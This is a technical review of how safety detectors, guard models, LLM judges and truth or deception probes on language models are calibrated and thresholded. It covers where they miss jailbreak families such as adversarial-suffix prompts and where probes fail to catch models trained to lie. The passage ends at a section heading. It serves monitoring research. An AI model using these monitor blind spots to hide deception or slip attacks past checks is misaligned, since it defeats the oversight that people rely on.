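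Chance can't explain most of these results. A threshold based on 200 prompts is imprecise, but Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that a true 5% threshold should rarely produce more than about 9% false positives in their tests, and most of the rates were higher. When they set MTK's threshold on equally small samples of ToxicChat, it produced fewer false positives than the Dolly threshold did, so the small number of calibration prompts isn't the cause either.

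The Dolly prompts got lower scores than real users' prompts. MTK and the linear probe had used other Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text, which may partly explain why they scored Dolly so low. Results were similar on WildChat, a second set of real prompts, where 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and chat model went over budget. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference, so mislabelled attacks probably don't account for the extra alarms.

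The curated threshold can also be too strict, as it was for one detector on Mistral. The detector flagged only 2.6% of harmless ToxicChat prompts, and resetting the threshold raised detection from 3.7% to 9.4%.

### Ranking failures and threshold failures

After Tehabsim and colleagues reset the thresholds on real prompts, false-positive rates came close to 5%, but almost all prompts from some jailbreak families still got through. The clearest case is SAA, a family of prompts that end in an adversarial suffix. MTK on Llama-2 had an AUROC of 0.942 for SAA but caught only 11.4% of the SAA prompts.

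These two figures are compatible if the attack scores are bunched together. Suppose every SAA prompt had the same score, higher than 94.2% of harmless prompts. The AUROC would be 0.942. A threshold that flags 5% of harmless prompts would lie just above the attacks and catch none of them, while one that flags 6% would catch them all. The measured scores came close to this, with detection of SAA rising from 11.4% to 100% as the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. If the harmless and attack scores had both been normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.942 would have meant about 72% detection at a 5% false-positive rate.

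This is a threshold failure because the detector ranks the attacks above most harmless prompts, but the threshold is slightly too high to catch them. A somewhat larger false-positive budget would solve it but produce about 40% more false alarms. The linear probe on Llama-3 has a ranking failure instead. Its AUROC for SAA was 0.586, so the attacks scored hardly higher than harmless prompts. Another detector, with an AUROC of 0.090, scored them lower than most harmless prompts. For either detector, no threshold with a tolerable false-positive rate would catch many of the attacks.

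Threshold failures were common. In 11 of the 16 combinations of an internal detector and a chat model, at least one family with 50 or more prompts had an AUROC of at least 0.85 and a detection rate below 20%. Excluding SAA reduced the count to nine.

Tehabsim and colleagues also replaced 200 of MTK's 800 harmful reference prompts with prompts resembling SAA, resetting the threshold each time. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, detection of SAA fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and the average for the other families fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. A detector can therefore improve greatly on the attack its developers are watching while getting worse on the rest, as it did on Llama-3.

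The chat models in this study are old and small, and the tests assume attackers who reuse published prompts. The study counts any flagged attack prompt as a detection, even if the prompt would not have produced anything harmful. Because of these limits, the exact rates may not hold elsewhere, but the arithmetic behind the failures is less affected.

### One threshold for many kinds of text

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested a probe on 18 datasets of harmless and malicious prompts, each time training it without the dataset used for the test. At a threshold of 0.5, the false-positive rate was 0.4% on Dolly but 17.4% on a collection of business emails. The two probes differed slightly because their training data left out different datasets, but the comparison suggests that the same threshold can produce very different false-positive rates on different kinds of text.

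The study also looked for the threshold with the best F1 score, which combines precision and detection into one number:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP, FP and FN are the numbers of correct detections, false alarms and missed cases. Across all the datasets combined, the best threshold was 0.01, which gave an F1 of 0.848, compared with 0.793 at the default of 0.5. The best threshold for individual datasets ranged from 0.01 to 0.73.

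Even a well-calibrated probe can have a low optimal threshold, so we need to calculate what the threshold should be. The denominator of F1 is the number of flagged prompts plus the number of malicious ones. Flagging one more prompt adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, 2p to the numerator, where p is the probability that the prompt is malicious. This raises F1 whenever p is greater than F1/2. If the probe were calibrated on the combined data, the best threshold would therefore be about 0.42. The actual optimum was 0.01, so many prompts with very low scores were malicious.

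Much of this may come from one dataset, BIPIA, which supplies about 29% of all the malicious prompts. About 95% of BIPIA is malicious, but the probe's training gave malicious and harmless prompts equal weight, so even a probe perfectly calibrated for balanced data would need a threshold of about 0.05 on BIPIA. The probe also ranked BIPIA's prompts poorly, with an AUROC of 0.655. Flagging every prompt would give an F1 of 0.976, so lowering the threshold improves the score even if the probe can't tell malicious prompts from harmless ones. This doesn't explain the result on deepset, a smaller dataset where the best threshold was also 0.01 but only 37% of prompts are malicious. The probe does seem to underestimate the probability that deepset's prompts are malicious.

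Fomin reports no ECE or Brier score for these tests, so the size of the calibration error is unknown. But the tests do measure how much ranking worsened. AUROC fell from 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where training and test prompts come from the same datasets, to 0.912 on datasets left out of training. Resetting a threshold can't recover that loss.

Thresholds can also reverse a comparison between two detectors. Fomin's probe caught 71.2% of jailbreaks at its default threshold, and a commercial-grade classifier, PromptGuard 2, caught 48.5%. But the probe flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts and PromptGuard 2 only 0.4%. When the probe's threshold was raised until it also flagged 0.4% of harmless prompts, it caught 20.4% of the jailbreaks.

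### Long prompts at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind faced a similar problem with the probes it developed to detect when users ask Gemini for help with cyberattacks. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), the company trained most of the probes on short prompts because training on long ones cost about 22 times as much. Users, however, can send prompts of up to a million tokens.

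The team chose each threshold by minimising a weighted average of error rates on validation data. A false alarm on ordinary traffic got a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless question about cybersecurity 2. All the validation prompts were short. The same thresholds gave very different results on long ones:

| Probe | False positives, short ordinary prompts | False positives, long ordinary prompts | Missed attacks in long prompts |
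|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Attention-weighted average | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Highest-scoring tokens, trained with attention | 1.88% | 44.0% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens, 20 components | 1.12% | 82.1% | 0.0% |
| Highest average within a short window | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% |

The pattern follows from how each probe combines its token scores. A harmful request of 100 tokens makes up 0.01% of a million-token prompt, so it has almost no effect on the average score. Taking the highest score avoids this problem, but longer harmless prompts have more chances to produce one extreme value. If each token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, a 1,000-token prompt would cause a false alarm 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time. Averaging over windows of ten tokens, a compromise between the two methods,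 worked much better in these tests.

The error rates don't show whether the failed probes ranked long prompts badly or only had the wrong thresholds. A probe that flags no harmless prompts and misses 88% of attacks might catch many more with a lower threshold. An AUROC computed on long prompts alone would help settle this, but Kramár and colleagues report only error rates at the chosen thresholds. In their comparison, probes with false-positive rates near 1% on short prompts had rates from 0.5% to 82% on long ones.

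### Calibration curves for high-stakes conversations

Few studies of probes report calibration directly, but McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) do in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They trained probes on synthetic conversations to recognise when a chatbot's answer could have serious consequences, as with medical or financial advice. They then plotted the probes' predicted probabilities against the share of conversations that GPT-4o had labelled high-stakes in six other datasets.

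Most of the curves lay above the diagonal, so the probes' probabilities were too low. Calibration was worst on conversations about mental health and on a set of medical dialogues. The medical set had only 86 dialogues, which is too few for a reliable curve.

The direction of this error depends on how common high-stakes conversations are in the test data. McKenzie and colleagues balanced every dataset so that half the conversations were high-stakes. If half of the conversations scored 0.3 in such a set are high-stakes, the probe's score is too low. But if only 5% of real conversations are high-stakes, about 5% of those scored 0.3 would be, and the same score would be much too high. The published curves therefore show miscalibration on balanced data, but they can't show whether the probes would overestimate or underestimate the probability of high stakes in real use.

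The way McKenzie and colleagues combined their probe with a larger model also depends on balance. Because they didn't trust the probe's probabilities, they sent the larger model the conversations closest to the probe's median score instead of those closest to 0.5. In a balanced set, the median is a reasonable guess at where the low-stakes and high-stakes groups meet. If 95% of conversations are low-stakes, the median lies well inside the low-stakes group. McKenzie and colleagues advise against using this rule in a real system.

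### Calibration of guard models

Guard models are language models trained to label requests or answers as safe or unsafe. Evaluators also use them to score other models, so their errors can affect published safety results. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured the ECE of nine guard models. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% for labelling requests and 11.4% for labelling answers. Several models assigned confidence above 90% to most of their verdicts, but were wrong more often than that confidence implies.

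The error also depended on which chatbot had written the answers. For the original Llama Guard, the ECE ranged from 10.5% on answers by Llama 2 to 49.4% on answers by Solar. If an evaluator compares two chatbots by the average probability of harm that a guard model assigns to their answers, part of the difference may come from the guard model's calibration error.

In the study by Liu and colleagues, the guard model WildGuard may have been mainly underconfident on jailbreak prompts, the opposite of the general pattern. It had an F1 of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9% on these prompts, which the study presents as a warning about its reliability. An F1 of 92.8% means that at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the share of wrong verdicts. If both figures come from the same predictions, at least 21.5 points of the ECE must come from verdicts that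 were right more often than their confidence implied.

Newer guard models have improved on some of these figures. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) built one that compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain the text. Its ECE was 0.088, compared with 0.138 for Qwen3Guard, a conventional guard model. But the new model's probabilities of "unsafe" assume that safe and unsafe texts are equally common, so they would be too high for ordinary traffic unless the developer corrected for the true share of unsafe texts.

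Models that predict whether a guard model's verdict is right can also rank well but be poorly calibrated. In tests on unfamiliar datasets, *CorrectGuard* (2026) found that these predictors kept a high AUROC, but the best ECE was 0.206. They could still pick out the verdicts most in need of review, but their probabilities were unreliable.

Letting a guard model abstain can hide the same weakness. *UniGuard* (2026) tested a policy in which the guard classifies a case only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and passes the rest to a person or a stronger model. A version without calibration training had a high F1 on the cases it classified, but only because it classified far fewer cases. Reporting F1 without the share of cases classified would make this less useful guard look good.

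When guard models reason before they answer, extreme confidence can prevent developers from choosing a stricter threshold, as well as distorting measurement. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that 99.8% of one such model's scores were practically 0 or 1. If 3% of harmless prompts share the top score, the developer has to flag all of them or none, so no threshold can flag just 1%. At a false-positive budget of 1%, the model kept only about a tenth of its usual detection rate. A guard that gave its label without reasoning had smoother scores and an ECE of 4.3%. If the ties come from rounding, reading the scores as logits might restore some of the lost order.

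### Calibration of judges

The language models that grade answers in safety evaluations have a related problem. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) asked judges to choose the better of two answers and compared several ways of estimating how likely each choice was to be right. These included asking the judge for its confidence and training a linear probe on its activations to minimise the Brier score.

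The results depended on how hard the benchmark was. These are the ECE values for one judge, a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Benchmark | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench, harder | 0.263 | 0.135 |
| RewardBench, easier | 0.007 | 0.190 |

On RewardBench, the judge's stated confidence looks almost perfectly calibrated. Radharapu and colleagues explain that judges are usually right on this benchmark, so a judge that is always confident will seem well calibrated. A judge that always stated 0.95 confidence would have an ECE of 0.02 on a benchmark where it was right 93% of the time, and 0.30 where it was right 65% of the time. A low ECE on an easy benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a judge is less confident when it is wrong.

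Radharapu and colleagues describe the probe's low confidence on RewardBench as caution, which they consider useful where mistakes have serious consequences. The probe may instead have learned how often judges are right on its training data and applied that rate to an easier benchmark. This would be the same error as using a detector calibrated on balanced data when harmful requests are rare. An evaluator could test this by adding a single constant to the probe's log-odds on RewardBench. If that removed most of the calibration error, the base rate would be the main cause.

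### AUROC or detection at a low false-positive rate

Tehabsim and colleagues argue that evaluations should prioritize the true-positive rate at a strict false-positive rate, such as 1%, for each kind of attack. The argument is strongest where harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service gets a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. A false-positive rate of 5% would produce nearly 50,000 false alarms a day, so performance at false-positive rates of 20% or 50% hardly matters to the company. But the AUROC weights all false-positive rates equally.

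The better detector on one measure can also be the worse one on the other. On Llama-3, MTK had a higher average AUROC than the linear probe (0.962 compared with 0.938), but at a 1% budget it caught only 17.4% of the jailbreaks, while the probe caught 41.6%. At a 5% budget, MTK caught more, 74.2% compared with 68.3%. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe also had a high mean AUROC, above 0.91, but its detection rate was only 43% at a 1% false-positive rate.

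The AUROC is still useful because it uses all the scores, whereas the TPR at 1% depends on a few extreme ones. Tehabsim and colleagues measured false positives on 500 prompts, where 1% is only five, and the actual rates for MTK and the probe on Llama-3 came from three and two flagged prompts, respectively. The AUROC is also better for diagnosing why a detector missed an attack. A detection rate near zero is consistent with both MTK's threshold failure and the probe's ranking failure on SAA, but the AUROC distinguishes them.

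The right false-positive rate also depends on what happens to a flagged request. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that 20 to 40% could be acceptable for a probe that uses little compute and only passes conversations to a more thorough monitor. A ranking based on the TPR at a 1% false-positive rate could then put the wrong probe first. For a monitor that blocks users directly, the TPR at a low false-positive rate is the relevant measure, and the AUROC can't replace it. Where detection changes as steeply with the false-positive rate as it did for SAA, even the TPR at a single low rate is misleading, and the evaluator should report it at several nearby rates.

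Neither measure shows when scores have shifted relative to a fixed threshold. To compute the TPR at a 1% false-positive rate, an evaluator normally picks a new threshold that flags exactly 1% of the harmless test prompts. Adding a constant to every score moves that threshold by the same amount and leaves the TPR unchanged. In the normal-curve example, detection at a 16% false-positive rate is 84% both before and after the shift, even though the company's fixed threshold now flags 69% of harmless requests. To detect the problem, an evaluator has to apply the old threshold to current harmless traffic and count the false alarms.

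## Probe accuracy and whether a probe reads the property or the confidence

Resetting a threshold can correct a probe's error rates only if the probe ranks cases by the property it is meant to measure. A truth probe might instead rank statements by how confident the model is in them. The two rankings are similar as long as the model is usually right when it is confident, but they differ when the model is confidently wrong, which is when a truth probe would be most useful for monitoring.

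### How a truth probe can learn confidence

To train a truth probe, researchers label a set of statements as true or false and run the model on each one. At a chosen layer and token, the model's activations are a list of several thousand numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. The mass-mean method computes the weights by subtracting the average activations of false statements from those of true ones. Logistic regression adjusts the weights until the scores, converted to probabilities, fit the labels as well as possible. Researchers then test the probe on statements left out of training, usually by measuring its AUROC.

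Suppose a model's activations contain just two numbers. One is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The other is 2 when the model is sure of a statement, meaning that it gives the statement a high probability, and −2 when it is unsure. If the model is sure of 90% of the true statements and 10% of the false ones, the mass-mean weights are in the ratio 1 to 1.6, so confidence counts for more than truth:

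| Statement | Share of training set | Correct label | Label if the probe read only confidence | Mass-mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, model sure | 45% | True | True | 4.2 |
| True, model unsure | 5% | True | False | −2.2 |
| False, model sure | 5% | False | True | 2.2 |
| False, model unsure | 45% | False | False | −4.2 |

With a threshold of zero, this probe is 90% accurate, but it mislabels every false statement that the model is sure of. Its AUROC is 0.99, but would be zero on a test set that contained only the two middle rows. Logistic regression would rely less on confidence here, because truth alone separates the training set perfectly.

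Some training sets give no method a way to separate truth from confidence:

| Statements in the training set | Can the labels separate truth from confidence? |
|---|---|
| True and sure, false and unsure | No, both fit every label |
| True and unsure, false and sure | No, truth and lack of confidence both fit every label |
| True and sure, false and sure | Yes, confidence is always the same |
| All four kinds in equal numbers | Yes, confidence fits only half the labels |

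Simple facts tend to produce the kind of set in the first row. A model that has learned where Krasnodar is will assign a high probability to "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia" and a low probability to the same sentence with "South Africa" in place of "Russia". Testing on more facts of this kind would not reveal the problem.

### Comparing a probe with the model's own answer

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) ran a control for this while studying how often two models accept the same false claim. They asked 15 open models, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, whether each claim was true. They used the probability of "Yes" as the model's signed confidence, which is near 1 when the model is sure the claim is true and near 0 when it is sure the claim is false.

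For each model, they kept the half of the claims on which this probability was furthest from 0.5. They then subtracted the signed confidence's AUROC from the probe's AUROC. A positive result means the probe has information the model's answer lacks.

| Dataset | Confident answers that were wrong | Median advantage, mass-mean | Median advantage, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions) | 39% | +0.18 | +0.30 |
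| RTE (whether one text follows from another) | 26% | +0.05 | +0.02 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 18% | +0.01 | +0.07 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 17% | +0.02 | +0.12 |
| Geometry of Truth (simple facts) | 12% | +0.03 | +0.13 |

On TruthfulQA, both kinds of probe beat the signed confidence for all 15 models, so those probes were not simply copying it. Their advantage ranged from 0.03 and 0.06 for the 405-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.36 and 0.44 for Gemma 4 31B. Some of this variation may be because the study used no chat formatting and turned reasoning off, which may have made some models' answers unusually poor and their probes look better by comparison.

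A probe's advantage over the models' answers also doesn't prove that it reads truth. The probes were trained on labelled examples from the same dataset, while the models answered without them, so a probe could have learned the typical wording of wrong answers in TruthfulQA.

The lack of an advantage is just as hard to interpret. Suppose a model gives only two probabilities, one high and one low, and is wrong equally often about true and false claims. The AUROC of its signed confidence is then 1 minus its error rate. If it is wrong on 2% of the claims, a perfect truth probe would score only 0.02 higher than a probe that perfectly copies the model's confidence. Gorbett and colleagues give this limited room for improvement as the reason for the small advantages on RTE, IMDB and BoolQ.

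Two scores can also have the same AUROC but make different mistakes. A probe might correct half of the model's confident errors and misrank an equal number of other claims. It would then have no advantage over the model's confidence, even though it isn't a copy of it. A large disadvantage is evidence against copying, since a copy would do as well as the original. The logistic probe for one 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.22 below the model's signed confidence on RTE, but RTE has only 277 claims, so a badly fitted probe is the more likely explanation.

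### Making the false answer more probable

A more direct test separates truth from confidence. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected pairs of answers in which a model gave the correct answer as an ordinary assistant and a false one while playing a character such as a conspiracy theorist. The correct answer had the higher likelihood in 83.1% of pairs, so a detector using only likelihood would have ranked most pairs correctly.

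To reverse this, they wrote a long game in which the model earned points for wrong answers to questions such as "Is 11 a prime number?" By the final round, the false answer was more probable in every pair. In a second test, only the incorrect reply followed the instructions. The prompt asked for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the replies were a correct 13 in round brackets and an incorrect 11 in square ones. They also placed both the correct and false answers after the prompt that set up the character.

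These are some of the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, where 0 means that the detector ranked every false answer above every correct one:

| What the detector learned from | Both answers after the character prompt | False answer more probable | False answer more compliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.105 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.141 |
| Characters with a motive to lie | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.393 |
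| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.901 | 0.639 | 0.032 |
| True facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.170 |
| Facts plus forced wrong answers | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A detector that responded only to likelihood would score 0 in the third column, and none scored near 0. Likelihood may still have influenced the detectors with middling scores. Compliance had a much stronger effect. All but one of the detectors from earlier work scored below chance on the compliance test, and the exception ranked answers backwards on several other tests.

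The two cues overlap, because a reply in the wrong brackets is probably also unlikely, and the study does not report likelihoods for the compliance test. Still, the first two detectors in the table ranked every pair correctly when the false answer was more probable, so likelihood probably does not explain why they failed on compliance. However, the game's prompts state the correct answer next to each question, so a detector could pass by checking whether the reply matched the prompt, without detecting what the model takes to be true.

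Von Klinski and colleagues developed the detector in the last row. Its training data include questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, such as "always answer with No" when the correct answer is yes. The model gives the false answer more than 99% of the probability shared by the two options, but that answer is still labeled "false". These examples supply the two middle rows of the four-case table, which are true statements that the model assigns low probability and false statements that it assigns high probability.

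Adding them to the facts in the first row, without introducing new topics, raised the compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000 and the score with the character prompt from 0.885 to 0.975. That detector already had a perfect score on likelihood, so the gain probably came from removing the compliance cue. At least one other cue has not been identified. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" detector scored at least 0.990 on likelihood, compliance and a third test about a character's private beliefs, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the character prompt.

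### When truth and the expected answer coincide

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that the choice of training examples can give a truth probe an AUROC near zero, which can look as if the model has learned to hide what it knows. In the paper's game, the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report it truthfully to an ally and give the opposite value to a rival.

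In conversations with allies, the secret bit and the expected answer are always equal. A probe trained only on those conversations can't tell the two apart, just as a probe trained on easy facts can't distinguish truth from confidence. With rivals, the expected answer is always the opposite of the secret bit, so a probe's AUROCs for the two add up to 1.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals on every trial. At the model's final layer, probes trained only on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth when tested on conversations with rivals. Their AUROC was 0.994 for the false answer the model was supposed to give. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 for the truth on the same activations, so the information was still there.

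The second kind of probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled conversations with rivals, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of separating the two labels. The probe may also have detected only a stored copy of the bit from the prompt. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. For a model instructed to deceive rivals, the probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, which is evidence against simple copying.

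Confidence is a poor explanation for the AUROC of 0.006, and the expected answer is a better one. An AUROC that low means the score is higher for almost every 0 than for almost every 1, and a model has no obvious reason to be surer of its answer for one value than for the other. Jayabahu also checked whether probes were more likely to rank the bit backwards when the model was surer of its answers to rivals. An instructed Mistral-7B was slightly surer than one version of Llama 3.1 8B, but Mistral's AUROC was 0.970 and Llama's was 0.080. This comparison is weak, because Mistral answered even allies truthfully only 53% of the time.

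With one prompt for Llama 3.1 8B, two probes were both 100% accurate in conversations with allies, but their AUROCs with rivals were 0.080 and 0.986. Ordinary validation on honest conversations would not have shown a developer which probe was better.

### Following a probe through a conversation

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained a probe to predict whether a model's first answer to a trivia question was correct, then applied it unchanged to later answers in the same conversation. Tran compared it with three measures of confidence: the confidence the model stated, the likelihood of its answer, and the probability it gave to "true" when asked whether its answer was true. These are the AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B before and after the user objected and suggested a wrong answer:

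| Score | First answer | Answer after the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.564 | 0.729 |
| Likelihood of the answer | 0.852 | 0.630 |
| Probe | 0.848 | 0.649 |
| Probability that its answer is true | 0.852 | 0.862 |

It is doubtful that the probe had learned likelihood, even though the two declined similarly. When the user simply asked again, 81 wrong answers stayed wrong, but the probe's estimate that they were right rose by 0.38 on average. Among answers that stayed wrong, changes in the probe's estimate were at most weakly correlated with changes in likelihood (rank correlations between −0.09 and 0.27).

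Tran concludes that on this model the probe follows whether the model keeps its answer, which Tran calls persistence. Part of the rise occurred because the probe had been trained on the first answers to the same questions, so its estimates for wrong answers started close to zero and had little room to fall. When probes were tested on their training questions, the estimates rose in all 24 combinations of model and dataset. On questions kept out of training, they still rose by 0.32 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.20 for Llama 3 8B when the user asked again, but four other models showed no consistent rise.

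Even for Qwen2.5-7B, persistence is only one possible explanation. The estimate rose by 0.40 on the 67 of 81 answers that kept exactly the same wording, and by 0.32 on the 14 whose wording changed. If some of those 14 were new wrong answers, persistence couldn't explain the rise on them, because the model hadn't kept its answer. The probe may instead generalise badly from first answers to answers later in a conversation. The same problem could affect any study that uses a probe to check stated reasoning across different prompts, as Sarfati and colleagues did.

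### Deception probes on unfamiliar data

Failure to generalise is also the main candidate explanation in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026). Bajwa and Poesio trained five deception probes on Llama 3.1 8B, using 306 true facts. Each fact appeared once after a prompt describing the assistant as honest and once after a prompt describing it as deceptive. They cut off the last five words of each fact so that the model could still finish it truthfully or falsely.

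| Test data | AUROC, worst to best probe |
|---|---|
| New facts in the same format | 0.948 to 1.000 |
| AI Liar: same answer, different prompts | 0.818 to 0.992 |
| Roleplaying: same prompt, different answers | 0.554 to 0.706 |
| Both unfamiliar sets combined | 0.571 to 0.722 |

On the combined set, the best probe caught only 7.5% of the deceptive answers at a 1% false-positive rate. The combined AUROC mostly reflects Roleplaying, which has 742 examples compared with 54 in AI Liar.

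Bajwa and Poesio suggest that the probes did badly on Roleplaying because it differs more from the training data and because their model is small. An earlier probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 reached 0.964 on the same test. Their high-stakes probes also got worse on unfamiliar conversations, where the range of scores fell from 0.885–0.996 to 0.686–0.774, so the problem isn't limited to deception.

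A spurious feature could contribute as well. In the training data and in AI Liar, only the prompt distinguishes honest cases from deceptive ones, so a probe can succeed by detecting a prompt that encourages deception. In Roleplaying, the honest and deceptive answers follow the same prompt, so such a probe would do little better than chance.

Bajwa and Poesio did not test confidence, but it might play some part. A true fact is probably less likely after a prompt that says the assistant is deceptive, so likelihood would correlate with the training labels. In von Klinski and colleagues' study, the detector with the same training design (the row for honest and dishonest instructions) had the lowest score of any on the likelihood test for Llama 3.3 70B. But likelihood alone would not explain why the earlier probe did so much better on the larger model. Comparing the likelihoods of the honest and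 deceptive answers in Roleplaying would show whether the explanation is plausible.

Information about lies can be present in the activations even when a probe does badly on them. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, asked a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model whether its last response had been deceptive, inserted the reply "No", and applied probes to the activations at that point. They compared a probe trained on other data with one trained on half of each test dataset:

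| Kind of lie | AUROC, trained on other data | AUROC, trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself, such as being human | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Wrong answers to questions about hazardous topics | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.12 | 0.95 |

The gap is clear evidence that the first probe failed to generalise. An AUROC of 0.12 is too far below chance to be a likely result of random error, so the probe must have been tracking something negatively correlated with lying in that dataset. Compliance is one candidate, since a model that denies hazardous knowledge sounds like one that is following its safety training. Moustafa and colleagues did not test whether the probe was tracking compliance or confidence.

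The high scores in the last column don't prove that those probes detected lying. In the hazardous-knowledge dataset, the lies are denials, so a probe could do well just by telling denials from admissions. Adding honest denials, from questions the model can't answer, would show whether a probe detects lying or only denial.

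## Corrections and controls, and what each one assumes

An evaluator who suspects that confidence has distorted a score can choose from several corrections, each of which assumes something about what changed. If that assumption is wrong, the correction can leave the distortion in place or remove a real gain.

| Correction | What it assumes | What it removes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate each condition separately | Labelled examples from every condition | Average over- or underconfidence | Different temperatures can produce a drop by themselves |
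| Recompute the score over a range of temperatures | The shift multiplied all logits by one number | The part of a gain that such a shift can explain | Misses shifts that affect some inputs more than others |
| Compare items with equal confidence | Confidence doesn't affect the property, and the groups contain similar items | Differences in confidence | Erases real gains or compares different items |
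| Use ranks or log-odds | The logits still carry useful information | Ranks remove any change that keeps the order, and differences in log-odds remove added constants | Ranks hide threshold shifts, and log-odds magnify tiny changes near 0 and 1 |
| Normalise by attainable limits | The search finds the true limits | Differences in how many words a model relies on | Still depends on temperature if it uses probabilities |
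| Reset thresholds at a fixed FPR | The harmless examples resemble current traffic | A shift shared by all scores | Can't restore a lost ranking |
| Negative control | The control disturbs the model equally but leaves the property alone | General sensitivity to the disturbance | The control may touch the property too |
| Repeated sampling | Separate runs make separate errors | Random variation | A model can repeat the same mistake every time |

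### Why recalibration needs labels from the new data

Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 on two sets of questions, and is right on 90% of the first set and 60% of the second. An evaluator can't tell from the probabilities alone that the model's confidence on the second set needs correcting, because they are the same on both sets, so the evaluator has to know which answers were right.

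Fitting a temperature with labels from one dataset doesn't reliably keep a model calibrated on another. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) fitted a temperature for image classifiers on ordinary validation images, then tested it on images with 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths. The expected calibration error (ECE) was low for mild distortions but rose significantly as they got stronger. Temperature scaling still worked better than no correction. Under strong distortion, averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks usually worked better than temperature scaling, and five networks were enough for most of the benefit.

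The same problem affects deletion scores, so Decker and colleagues fit a separate temperature for each level of deletion, using labelled inputs with features missing.

### One temperature can't correct opposite errors

Even with the right labels, a single temperature moves all confidences in the same direction. Suppose a two-class model is overconfident on one group of messages and underconfident on another group of equal size:

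| Group | Right answers | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 1.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Second | 80% | 0.70 | 0.62 |

The best temperature is about 2.1 for the first group and about 0.6 for the second. The usual fitting method, which minimises cross-entropy loss, gives a single temperature of 1.74. This improves calibration for the first group but worsens it for the second, and the ECE rises from 0.095 to 0.107.

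Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, looked for such failures in two typed decision models, Laya, which has open weights, and Jev, which is available only through an API. Typed decision models take a text, a question and a list of options and return a probability for each option. For the English version of Laya, applying the fitted temperature of 0.75 increased the model's confidence and lowered its ECE from 0.059 to 0.047.

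They then considered a system that acts on answers with a confidence above 0.99 and sends the rest to a person for review, where a wrong action costs as much as 100 reviews. Temperature scaling raised the average cost per request from 0.83 to 1.01 reviews. These costs imply about 730 reviews and one wrong action per 1,000 requests before scaling, and about 510 reviews and five wrong actions after it. Scaling had improved calibration on average but may have worsened it at the top of the confidence range, where the threshold was.

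Four extra errors are weak evidence, and Brom and Weigang call the result suggestive. Five errors in about 490 automatic actions is also only 1%, roughly the most a calibrated model would produce at this threshold.

A low overall ECE can also hide calibration errors in particular groups. After temperature scaling, Laya's multilingual version had an ECE of 0.045 on Portuguese requests but 0.312 on requests about dates and times. Part of that gap is a statistical artefact, because ECE tends to be too high in small samples.

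### Very large logit margins

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, found that many instruction-tuned models put almost all their probability on one answer for nearly every multiple-choice question, so their confidence hardly varies. They argue that temperature scaling is ineffective in such cases because the differences between very large margins are mostly noise.

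This was their reason for not running a temperature sweep, so it is an untested argument. It is also too strong if it means that temperature can't improve calibration. Dividing a margin of 40 by a temperature of 20 gives a margin of 2 and a probability of 0.88, and a higher temperature reduced Gemma's calibration error in the study of causal questions described earlier.

The argument holds for ranking, because no temperature can separate right answers from wrong ones if their margins are similar. An evaluator can check this by calculating the AUROC from the saved logits rather than from rounded probabilities.

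### Recalibrating without labels

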